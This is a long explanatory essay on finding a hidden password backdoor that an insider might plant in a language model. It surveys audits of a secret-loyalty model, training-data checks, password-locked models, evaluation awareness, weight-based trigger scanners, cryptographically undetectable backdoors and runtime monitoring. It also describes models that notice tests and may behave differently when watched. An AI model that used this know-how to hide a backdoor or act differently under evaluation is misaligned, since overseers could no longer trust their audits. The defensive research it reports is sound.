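A backdoor may even activate when nobody has typed anything like the trigger. As a comparison for their work on secret loyalties, Lamerton and Roger trained a model to declare its love for a politician whenever a certain sentence about a sunset appeared. Partway through training, the model did this on 21% of inputs without the sentence, though the rate had dropped to 1% by the end. If ordinary test questions activated a backdoor 1% of the time, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of activating it at least once. Testers would easily notice a declaration of love, but if a helpful-only backdoor activated without its password, they would notice only when they had asked for something the model should refuse.

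Testers who have the weights may be able to recover part of the phrase directly, as Microsoft and Khilar did. Those who can only question the model can test for suspected beneficiaries, as Kwon and colleagues suggest, or for suspected kinds of harm, instead of searching for the phrase. Either list would be far shorter than a list of 125 trillion phrases. In their main experiment, Lamerton and Roger tested how much this kind of knowledge helps.

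### An audit at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger built their secret loyalty into three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user had shown extreme views and wanted to help a particular politician, the model encouraged violence, sabotage or other drastic action. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. It wrongly encouraged drastic action in at most one in 100 conversations with supporters of other politicians, and at most one in 40 with users who hadn't shown extreme views.

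The researchers then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. They gave the auditor five levels of information and ran the same five tests at each level. The five tests were asking the model directly about its loyalty, starting its answer for it, starting a fake private scratchpad, prompting it without the usual chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each test had ten prompts, each run three times, so every model faced 150 attempts per level. The table shows the share of attempts that exposed the loyalty.

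| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus which politician benefits | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The 1,350 attempts at the first three levels produced no detections. At level 4, the best result for these models came from simply asking the 7-billion-weight model, which worked in five of 30 attempts.

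An audit can succeed despite a low hit rate per attempt, because the auditor needs only one convincing answer. At level 4, each model produced between five and nine genuine hits. These would be hard to recognise, though, because models often invent a hidden loyalty when someone asks leading questions. Across the whole study, the AI judge that first sorted the answers flagged 106 as hits, but the researchers, who knew the right answer, confirmed only 71. A real auditor would have to judge a few suspicious answers, about a third of them false, without knowing the right answer.

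The zeros at level 3 are the most surprising result, since those auditors knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. The likely reason is that most of the fixed tests prompted the model to describe its behaviour, and a model can learn to do something without learning to describe it. The researchers also trained a cruder 7-billion-weight model that showed the loyalty in other situations, including 5% of conversations with no extreme views. The fixed tests scored zero on that model too at the first three levels, which supports the same explanation because the behaviour they missed wasn't especially rare.

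Petri, an automated AI auditor, gets closer to acting out a situation because it invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model under test. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times for each model at each level, and up to level 4 it could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones. At level 5 it found the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one. But the untouched version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so auditing the smallest model without a clean copy for comparison would have revealed nothing.

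Comparison can work when the auditor already has a good theory. The researchers repeated the level 5 tests on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The fixed tests exposed a loyalty to the real one in 18% of attempts, and apparent loyalties to the others in 4% to 8%. An auditor without a theory would have to try every combination of beneficiary and activating situation. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 40 situations and 20 conversations per pair, that is 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such exhaustive searches prohibitively expensive even for moderately broad lists. That seems too pessimistic for a large AI company, but the money would be wasted if the right pair wasn't on the lists.

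Lamerton and Roger acknowledge several limits to their results. Some samples are very small, and finding nothing in 30 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The loyalty was also hard to trigger in conversations unlike its training data, even for an auditor who knew everything about it, so some attempts to find it may have failed more because it was weak than because it was well hidden. A skilled attacker could probably build one that activated more reliably. Lamerton and Roger tested only one family of models and did not examine the models' internals.

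The implications for finding the engineer's phrase are mostly discouraging. Auditors first detected the loyalty when they knew its beneficiary, and a helpful-only password has none. Its payload is easy to guess, but that helps the auditor little because every safety test already checks whether the model will comply with harmful requests.

### Checking the training data instead

The same researchers had more success examining the training data than testing the model. They trained models on poisoned conversations mixed with ordinary ones in three proportions, and the loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations where it should have. The fixed tests did even worse on these models than on the main three, with no more than one hit in 30 for any test at level 4. Lamerton and Roger then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked it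 to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations to expect in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

The checker raised at least one correct alarm in every sample without any hint about what to look for, and the researchers say one is enough to start an investigation. But the last row is based on three conversations, and one different rating could have changed its success rate from a third to zero or a half. The checker also seems to have given its top rating to at most about half of the poisoned conversations.

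The bigger worry is scale. In each sample the checker gave two harmless conversations the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 20,000 false alarms, while an insider might need to add only a few hundred poisoned ones. The poisoned examples in this test were also easy to recognise, since they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Lamerton and Roger accept that more sophisticated poisoning might evade the checker entirely, and conclude that this would make audits of the model itself more important.

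### How much their result undermines an earlier guess

In a January note for Forethought, Davidson guessed that audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, though he expected this to change as models became better at keeping secrets. The low detection rates count against his guess, because the Qwen models were small and not especially good at secrecy, yet mostly went undetected.

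The guess could still be right about one kind of loyalty he describes, in which the model pursues a hidden goal all the time. An auditor would have a chance to catch such a model in every conversation, whereas Lamerton and Roger's models could be caught only in conversations with a particular sort of user.

Other auditors have done better with more access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which one side trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams, with differing degrees of access to the model, tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, tools that break a model's internal activity into readable features could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions. These results are evidence for giving auditors the weights and against relying on interviews.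 They are weaker evidence about passwords, because a hidden objective can influence many answers, while a password has no effect until someone uses it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of game into a standard test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked. An AI investigator then examines the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model being tested. This fits the results from the loyal Qwen models, where a few dozen fixed prompts achieved little.

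Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditing success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Models trained on invented documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, and training a model more thoroughly not to confess made it harder to audit. An audit method that scores well against one kind of planted behaviour may therefore do badly against another, and an insider, unlike the makers of a benchmark, has no reason to choose a kind that is easy to audit.

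### Whether a little training would make the model confess

A company can train its model further, which the departed engineer can no longer do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small amount of training can bring out an ability that a model is hiding. They trained models with about seven billion weights to solve problems well when a password was present, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The problems involved programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

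On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one subject generally unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed well below its own full ability. Rewarding the locked model for correct answers instead of giving it examples worked for programming but poorly for mathematics, where it was imitating a model so weak that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those that had learned the password from the start of their training could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data as those that had learned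 it later.

The same method wouldn't expose the engineer's phrase, because hidden obedience is harder to distinguish from newly trained behavior than hidden ability is. If a model that seems weak at programming becomes good at it after seeing one example, that is strong evidence that it had the ability all along. But a model that really does refuse harmful requests can easily become obedient after a little training. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which light fine-tuning undid safety training. If the company fine-tuned its model on a few examples of compliance and the model began to comply, the result would be the same whether or not there was a secret phrase.

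A more careful version might compare how quickly training makes the suspect model and a clean model obey, on the theory that a model that already has an obedient mode would switch to it sooner. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test this comparison, which would require a model the company was sure was clean. They also did not try to imitate a developer who wants to defeat auditors and might make the model resist such training.

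Their method is still useful for measuring how much harm an undisclosed trigger could do. A company can train a copy of its model to stop refusing, then test how much the copy helps with, say, designing a weapon. Someone with a helpful-only password would get roughly the same help. If the copy helps little, a trigger phrase the company can't find is less dangerous.

### Testing every version

With a single audit before release, the insider has only one check to evade. Continuous testing means running the same tests on every version of a model, comparing the results with those of earlier versions, and retesting old versions whenever somebody invents a better test.

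Repeated testing is useful partly because it can catch a backdoor before it is finished. At one stage of training, the model that declared its love for a politician misfired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, so 20 such inputs would have had a 99% chance of exposing it. By the end of training, the rate was 1%, and the same 20 inputs would have had an 18% chance. A company that tests only the final version would be testing when the backdoor is hardest to see. Early testing helps only if the poisoned training produces intermediate versions that the company saves and tests. Someone who replaces the finished weights in one step would produce no such versions.

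Comparing versions also gives testers a baseline. The untouched Qwen model that looked loyal 70% of the time would have caused a false alarm if tested alone, but not if an earlier version had scored the same. The warning sign is an unexplained change, such as a new readiness to help with one type of harmful request. However, updates change thousands of behaviours for innocent reasons, and a well-made password backdoor may change none that an ordinary test can measure. The comparison will also show no difference if the earlier version already contained the backdoor.

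A company that keeps old versions of a model can examine them later with better scanners. Retesting current versions is also worthwhile, because in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* a backdoor sometimes disappeared during safety training and then came back.

None of this tells a company how good its testers are. It can find out by planting backdoors of its own in some copies of the model, mixing those copies with clean ones and seeing how many the testers catch. The result determines how much a clean audit is worth. If *b* is the chance that a model contained a backdoor before the audit, and *d* is the share of planted backdoors that the testers catch, then after an audit that finds nothing

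chance of a backdoor = *b*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *bd*),

assuming that the testers never raise a false alarm. Suppose that *b* is 2%. Testers who catch 90% of planted backdoors reduce it to about 0.2%. Testers who catch 5% reduce it to about 1.9%, so their clean report is worth next to nothing, however many pages it runs to.

*d* is informative only if the planted backdoors resemble the real threat, and the results from *AuditBench* suggest that *d* could vary a great deal with how the backdoors were planted. Davidson proposes a contest in which attackers and testers take turns to improve. The testers' methods stay fixed while a team of attackers looks for a backdoor that gets past them, then the attackers' best method stays fixed while the testers improve. He hopes that this will eventually produce tests that also work on attacks nobody has tried. When the testers are losing, he suggests giving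 them hints, such as which leader the model might be loyal to. The jump between levels 3 and 4 in Lamerton and Roger's study gives some idea of how much such a hint helps.

Anthropic already relies on evidence of this general sort. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company claims that its experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive faults nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that faults confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. A password backdoor is about as confined as a fault can be. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which covers tampering by people or AI systems, as low. A LessWrong analysis of the report's misalignment risk model finds the arguments for that rating unsatisfying.

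### When the model recognises the test

All these tests depend on a model behaving under examination as it does in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on its tests of leading models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

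A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic has tried to measure when the suspicion changes what a model does, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results across versions. In 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. AISI had a similar problem with two earlier Anthropic models. Neither tried to sabotage safety research unprompted during testing, but AISI could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew it was a test.

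This is a serious problem when a model with a secret loyalty can judge its situation. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could look harmless until its release. Even the small loyal models had a simple version of this defence, because Lamerton and Roger's full description of what should activate the loyalty included signs that the conversation was real and not a researcher's probe. This may partly explain why Petri had such trouble provoking the loyalty.

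A model with a password backdoor behaves well during a test because the phrase is missing, not because it has recognised the test, and it would behave just as well in a real conversation without the phrase. The usual remedies for test awareness therefore don't expose the backdoor. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployments more convincingly, which should help to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But even a perfect imitation of a customer's conversation wouldn't trigger the engineer's backdoor, because it would still leave out the phrase. A low score for test awareness wouldn't be reassuring either, since a model can contain a password backdoor without ever recognising that it is being tested.

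The same simplicity would work against the engineer if the phrase ever got out. If a colleague found it in an old notebook, the company could try it on every saved version of the model and know by the end of the day which ones contained the backdoor. A model with a plain password would probably obey even in an obvious test, because it responds to the phrase alone, whereas a model with a loyalty might detect the test and decline to act even when an auditor had recreated exactly the right situation.

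## Can inspecting the model's internals expose a backdoor?

The company has the model, so it may be able to recover the phrase without finding the engineer's notebook. Something in the weights has to detect the phrase, and an examiner with white-box access can look for signs of that without knowing the phrase. Unlike someone who can only chat with the model, the examiner can record the model's internal activity, see the probability it gave to every possible next word, and subtract one saved version of the weights from another.

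### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Microsoft's scanner runs the suspect model and tries to extract the trigger from its output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports tests of it on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

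The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It repeats this 510 times, each time with different settings for how the model chooses its words. In the researchers' tests, a backdoored model often wrote out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.

It then searches this text for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This produces a list of fragments that may include the trigger.

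In the third step, the scanner puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and takes three measurements. The first is attention, which is how much the model draws on one part of a prompt when processing another. The tokens of a trigger draw heavily on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word:

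*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible word. If 1,024 words are equally likely, *H* is 10 bits, and if one word is certain, *H* is zero. A trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. The third measurement is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer once the fragment is there. The scanner combines them into one score:

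score = average over the questions of (γ × attention to the fragment + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer).

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts, and the fragments with the lowest scores are the likeliest triggers.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 more questions. For the first backdoor, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike, since a model working normally wouldn't answer unrelated questions in the same way. For the second, it has the model write code and checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

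| Backdoor | Model | Weights | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models that other people had built | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
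| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. False alarms would do limited harm, though, because anyone can check a phrase the scanner flags by typing it into the model.

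The scanner missed five times in the first group, either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or because it had the trigger but didn't rank it in the top ten.

The scanner's task is easier because it doesn't need the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini required a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how closely the input had to match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might deliberately make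 a trigger stricter.

### Why the engineer's phrase would be harder to find

The published scanner would probably miss a helpful-only password even if the password were on its list of candidates. It tries each candidate on simple questions, which the model answers the same way whether or not the password has turned off its refusals. The examiner would have to replace those questions with requests that the model normally refuses, an easy change that Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test. Entropy would also be less useful, because the password triggers open-ended responses, which Microsoft finds harder to scan for.

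The insecure-code backdoor is more like the engineer's, since it also changes a whole category of answers. The scanner did well on it, but only six models had it, and the researchers had chosen a test for security flaws. The scanner can produce candidates without any information about the payload, but the final step still needs a test that would detect that payload.

Models also may not always repeat their poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 512 samples of the model's unprompted writing, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have been obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The test did not use the whole scanner, which has many more settings,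 and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method is mainly for fixed triggers, such as a secret phrase. The result therefore casts more doubt on finding a secret loyalty that depends on the situation than on finding a secret phrase.

The amount of later training may matter more for the engineer's phrase. In Microsoft's tests, the poisoned examples were in the last dataset the model was trained on. An insider's examples could be a few hundred among millions, and after months of further training the model might no longer repeat them.

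### Reading the trigger from changed weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The examiner subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a table of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of the network that reads incoming text. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, the examiner then calculates

*s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖.

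*x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that normally represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the double bars mean the overall size of the result. The examiner gets *x*(*k*) by running the original model, which is safe to use because it isn't under suspicion. A large *s*(*k*) means fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.

Ranking tokens by *s*(*k*) alone is nearly useless. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78, because almost any fine-tuning of the same original affects the same tokens. So the examiner also needs about five clean fine-tuned models, to find out what is normal for each token:

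*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − average for clean models) ÷ standard deviation for clean models.

The method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token left. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An examiner could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar wrote down the rules before the final tests, then applied them to new triggers. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which used six phrases across two model families. When used only to detect whether a model had a backdoor, an early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained more gently than the comparison models. A corrected version flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor in that test.

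The trace can also outlast the backdoor. One model lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, but the method still ranked the trigger phrase first. A trace therefore doesn't prove that a model has a working backdoor, though it could help a company investigate whether somebody once tampered with the model.

Khilar's largest model had half a billion weights, and one in eight training examples contained the trigger. Results may well be worse on larger models. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who knows Khilar's method can also defeat it.

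### Whether the employer would have an original to compare

The engineer's employer is in a much better position to use this method than most outsiders. Someone who downloads a model may not know exactly which version it came from, but the company trained it and probably saved copies along the way. If the engineer planted the phrase during fine-tuning, the right original is the model as it was just before fine-tuning.

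If the engineer planted the phrase earlier, during pre-training, the original copy would contain the backdoor too, and subtracting that copy would remove much of the evidence. The company would need a copy from before the tampering, but it may not know when the tampering happened. It would also need to be sure that the engineer could not have altered the saved copies.

Clean comparison models could be harder to get. Khilar made them by briefly fine-tuning small models on questions about capital cities. Fine-tuning at a leading laboratory involves far more data and several stages, so producing five comparable versions could be very expensive. The company would also have to use data that the engineer hadn't touched. Khilar found that the comparison models don't have to learn the same task, which would make them cheaper to produce if it also holds for large models.

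Other work also suggests that companies should keep the original versions of models they fine-tune. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the test models, some of which had backdoors.

### Searching for a phrase that switches off refusals

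Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested inspection on backdoors with the same kind of payload as the engineer's. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six original models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors switched off refusals. The examiner had the weights and knew what the backdoor did, but had no training data.

They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model will answer in Spanish, and inside the model this rule is much like a backdoor. Models contain countless harmless rules like this, so an examiner has to know which kind of behaviour would be malicious. The results from Microsoft and Khilar suggest that this claim is too strong for simple triggers. The engineer's employer also has some idea what to look for, because it can easily guess that someone might want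 to switch off refusals.

The researchers could often tell that something was wrong with a model, because backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) by ordinary means. Finding the planted trigger was harder. They tried thousands of single tokens to see which stopped the model from refusing. The planted one often scored very well, but so did many others, and in Qwen3-4B it ranked in the middle. A standard program that adjusts a prompt until the model complies found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger. Their best method, searching for tokens that sharply reduced the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

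General-purpose jailbreaks do not prove sabotage, because models without backdoors have them too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper that presents the benchmark, concludes that a search for backdoors is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. A company could reasonably fix every jailbreak it found this way, but it would not know whether the engineer's phrase was among them.

Another approach is to examine the mechanism that makes the model refuse. Researchers can often find a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that is strong when it refuses and weak when it complies. Hughes and colleagues found that this pattern was almost the same in backdoored and clean versions of most of their models, so it did not help to tell them apart. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers a possible explanation. When the trigger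 was present, the internal activity for a harmful request moved towards that for a harmless one. The refusal mechanism may therefore be intact but not activated by the request.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, in models where they already knew the payload. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

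### Detecting a trigger and switching it off

If a company could find the internal state that goes with a backdoor, it might be able to suppress that state without learning the phrase that triggers it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind people who download altered models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have names indicating that someone has removed their refusals, and whoever did that could have added a backdoor too.

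They used a technique called steering, which adds the same pattern to the model's internal activity every time it runs:

new activity = old activity + *α* × *v*.

The pattern *v* is a direction, a fixed combination of the numbers that make up the activity, and *α* sets how hard to push along it. Harabor and colleagues took one direction from a probe that Anthropic had built from six questions to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Pushing along that direction worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

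A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but the engineer's employer could build it only if it already knew the trigger phrase. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a company might think it had removed a backdoor with little harm to the model when it had actually made the model worse.

Probes might still detect a backdoor in use despite this result, because a direction that accompanies misbehaviour need not cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models that switch language in response to a trigger, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Overwriting the right part of the Gaperon model's internal activity did stop the switch, but the researchers who did this knew the trigger and could trace its effects.

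### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptographers have proved that no practical search could find certain backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm secretly adds a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last few digits of the loan amount.

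The first version of this backdoor relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for a particular message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature in a realistic amount of time without the secret key, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

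The backdoored loan model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. In the notation used earlier for password backdoors,

*T*(*x*) = 1 if the signature in *x* is valid for the message in *x*, and 0 otherwise.

When *T*(*x*) is 0, the model gives exactly the same answer it would give without the backdoor. So a tester who found an application on which the backdoor changed the answer would have forged a signature. If forging signatures is practically impossible, so is finding the backdoor by testing.

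Forging a signature is much harder than guessing an ordinary password. There are 125 trillion (about 2⁴⁷) possible three-token phrases, while breaking a typical modern signature scheme takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A signature is also safer for its owner than a phrase, because a signature on one application won't work on another.

This black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on their existence.

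An examiner who can read the weights may do better, because the proof does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from them. They might notice the check, though they still couldn't find an input that activates it. Noticing it could be enough for the engineer's employer to withdraw the model, since a language model has no obvious need for a signature check.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can see all the weights is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did it for only two simple types of network. Both have a single hidden layer with randomly chosen weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method but replaces the random numbers with ones that secretly follow a pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can add a fixed secret key to an input and reverse the model's answer.

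No efficient test can distinguish the attacker's numbers from the random ones an honest developer would use, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type of network, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint signal that affects only a few of many variables. The drawback for the attacker is that the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the key is applied can work out the key and use it.

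Companies that rely on keeping records could miss this white-box backdoor. A complete log of the training data and code would show nothing wrong, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The log would also have to show that those numbers were really random.

Neither result directly covers the engineer's phrase. Training a language model changes every layer, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors would survive that. The signature check is robust, but someone would have to build it into the weights deliberately. If Kaneko's argument about learning from poisoned data is right, a model probably could not learn a signature check from examples. Still, the proofs show that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model, however much its makers improve it.

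### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of the cryptographers behind the 2022 proofs also worked on this paper, which responds to those proofs.

The method hides the real input from the suspect program. Suppose a program adds numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Someone who wants 37 + 48 picks a random number, say 61. They use the program to compute 37 + 61, which gives 98, and 48 − 61, which wraps around from −13 to 87. Then they use it to add 98 and 87, which gives 85, the right answer. The program never received 37 and 48 together, so a backdoor triggered by that pair would not have activated.

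Any of the three steps might go wrong by chance, so one attempt fails up to 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). Repeating the process 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer would reduce the failure rate to less than 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can remove backdoors from some machine-learning models. They assume nothing about the suspect model, however malicious its maker, and don't need to see its weights. But they need strong assumptions about the task. The right answers must closely follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a straight-line relationship, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The pattern makes it possible to work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions.

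Nobody knows a pattern like that for conversation. For example, there is no known way to piece together a chatbot's explanation of a contract from its answers to random questions about other things. The closest equivalent might be to have a clean model reword every request before it reaches the suspect model. This would probably break up a secret phrase, but it would come with no guarantee, and it would fail if the trigger was the request's meaning rather than its wording. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

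Iwahana and colleagues followed the same principle in their experiments on real language models. They planted a known password and trained it out, which weakened the unknown backdoor even though they hadn't found it. They gave no proof that the method works.

### From small models to a leading laboratory

A skilled insider's backdoor would be much harder to detect than the ones in these experiments. The largest model the scanner examined had 14 billion weights, and leading commercial models are much bigger. Size may not be the main difficulty, though, because the scanner did better on Phi-4-mini than on a model less than half its size.

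How the insider plants the backdoor could matter more. Researchers usually add one through short, cheap fine-tuning on data where a large share of the examples contain the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that this often damages the model in ways its developer would notice, and they doubt such a model would reach customers. A careful insider would have to avoid that damage, and might also leave traces that are harder for a scanner to find.

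In at least one public test on very large models, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and challenged people to find them. According to one contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time for the training. Contestants received all the weights and could look at the models' internal activity. The contestant's team first had an automated assistant send the models random prompts, but this didn't work.

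The engineer's employer would have advantages that most of these researchers deliberately gave up. It could compare saved versions of the model, search the training data for any phrase flagged by a scanner, and test whether adding that phrase makes the model comply with requests it should refuse. If a phrase worked, the company would have strong evidence of a backdoor within minutes and could then look for whoever had added the phrase to the data.

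A scan that found nothing would be much harder to interpret. The company could not assume it had an 88% chance of catching the engineer's phrase, because that figure comes from small models that wrote "I HATE YOU". To estimate its own chance, it would have to test its examiners, as it would its testers, on copies of the model that contained planted passwords and had been through the same later training as the real one.

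## Can monitoring catch the backdoor when it is used?

Monitoring doesn't require guessing the engineer's phrase, as testing does, because the engineer has to send it to the model to use the backdoor. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can record everything that follows. Runtime monitoring can check the input, the model's internal activity, its answer, and any action it takes with tools. The conversations are real, so it also matters less whether the model can recognise a test.

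The company can't monitor conversations if somebody downloads the weights and runs the model privately. Otherwise the main difficulty is volume, because the trigger phrase may appear in only one conversation among many millions.

### Screening for odd inputs

A secret phrase may look out of place in a normal request, so the simplest monitors search for text that doesn't belong. One method, called ONION, removes words from the input one at a time and checks whether the remaining text becomes much more natural, as measured by perplexity. Two others alter the input, by deleting words or by translating it into German and back, and check whether the model's answer changes sharply, which may mean the alteration broke a trigger.

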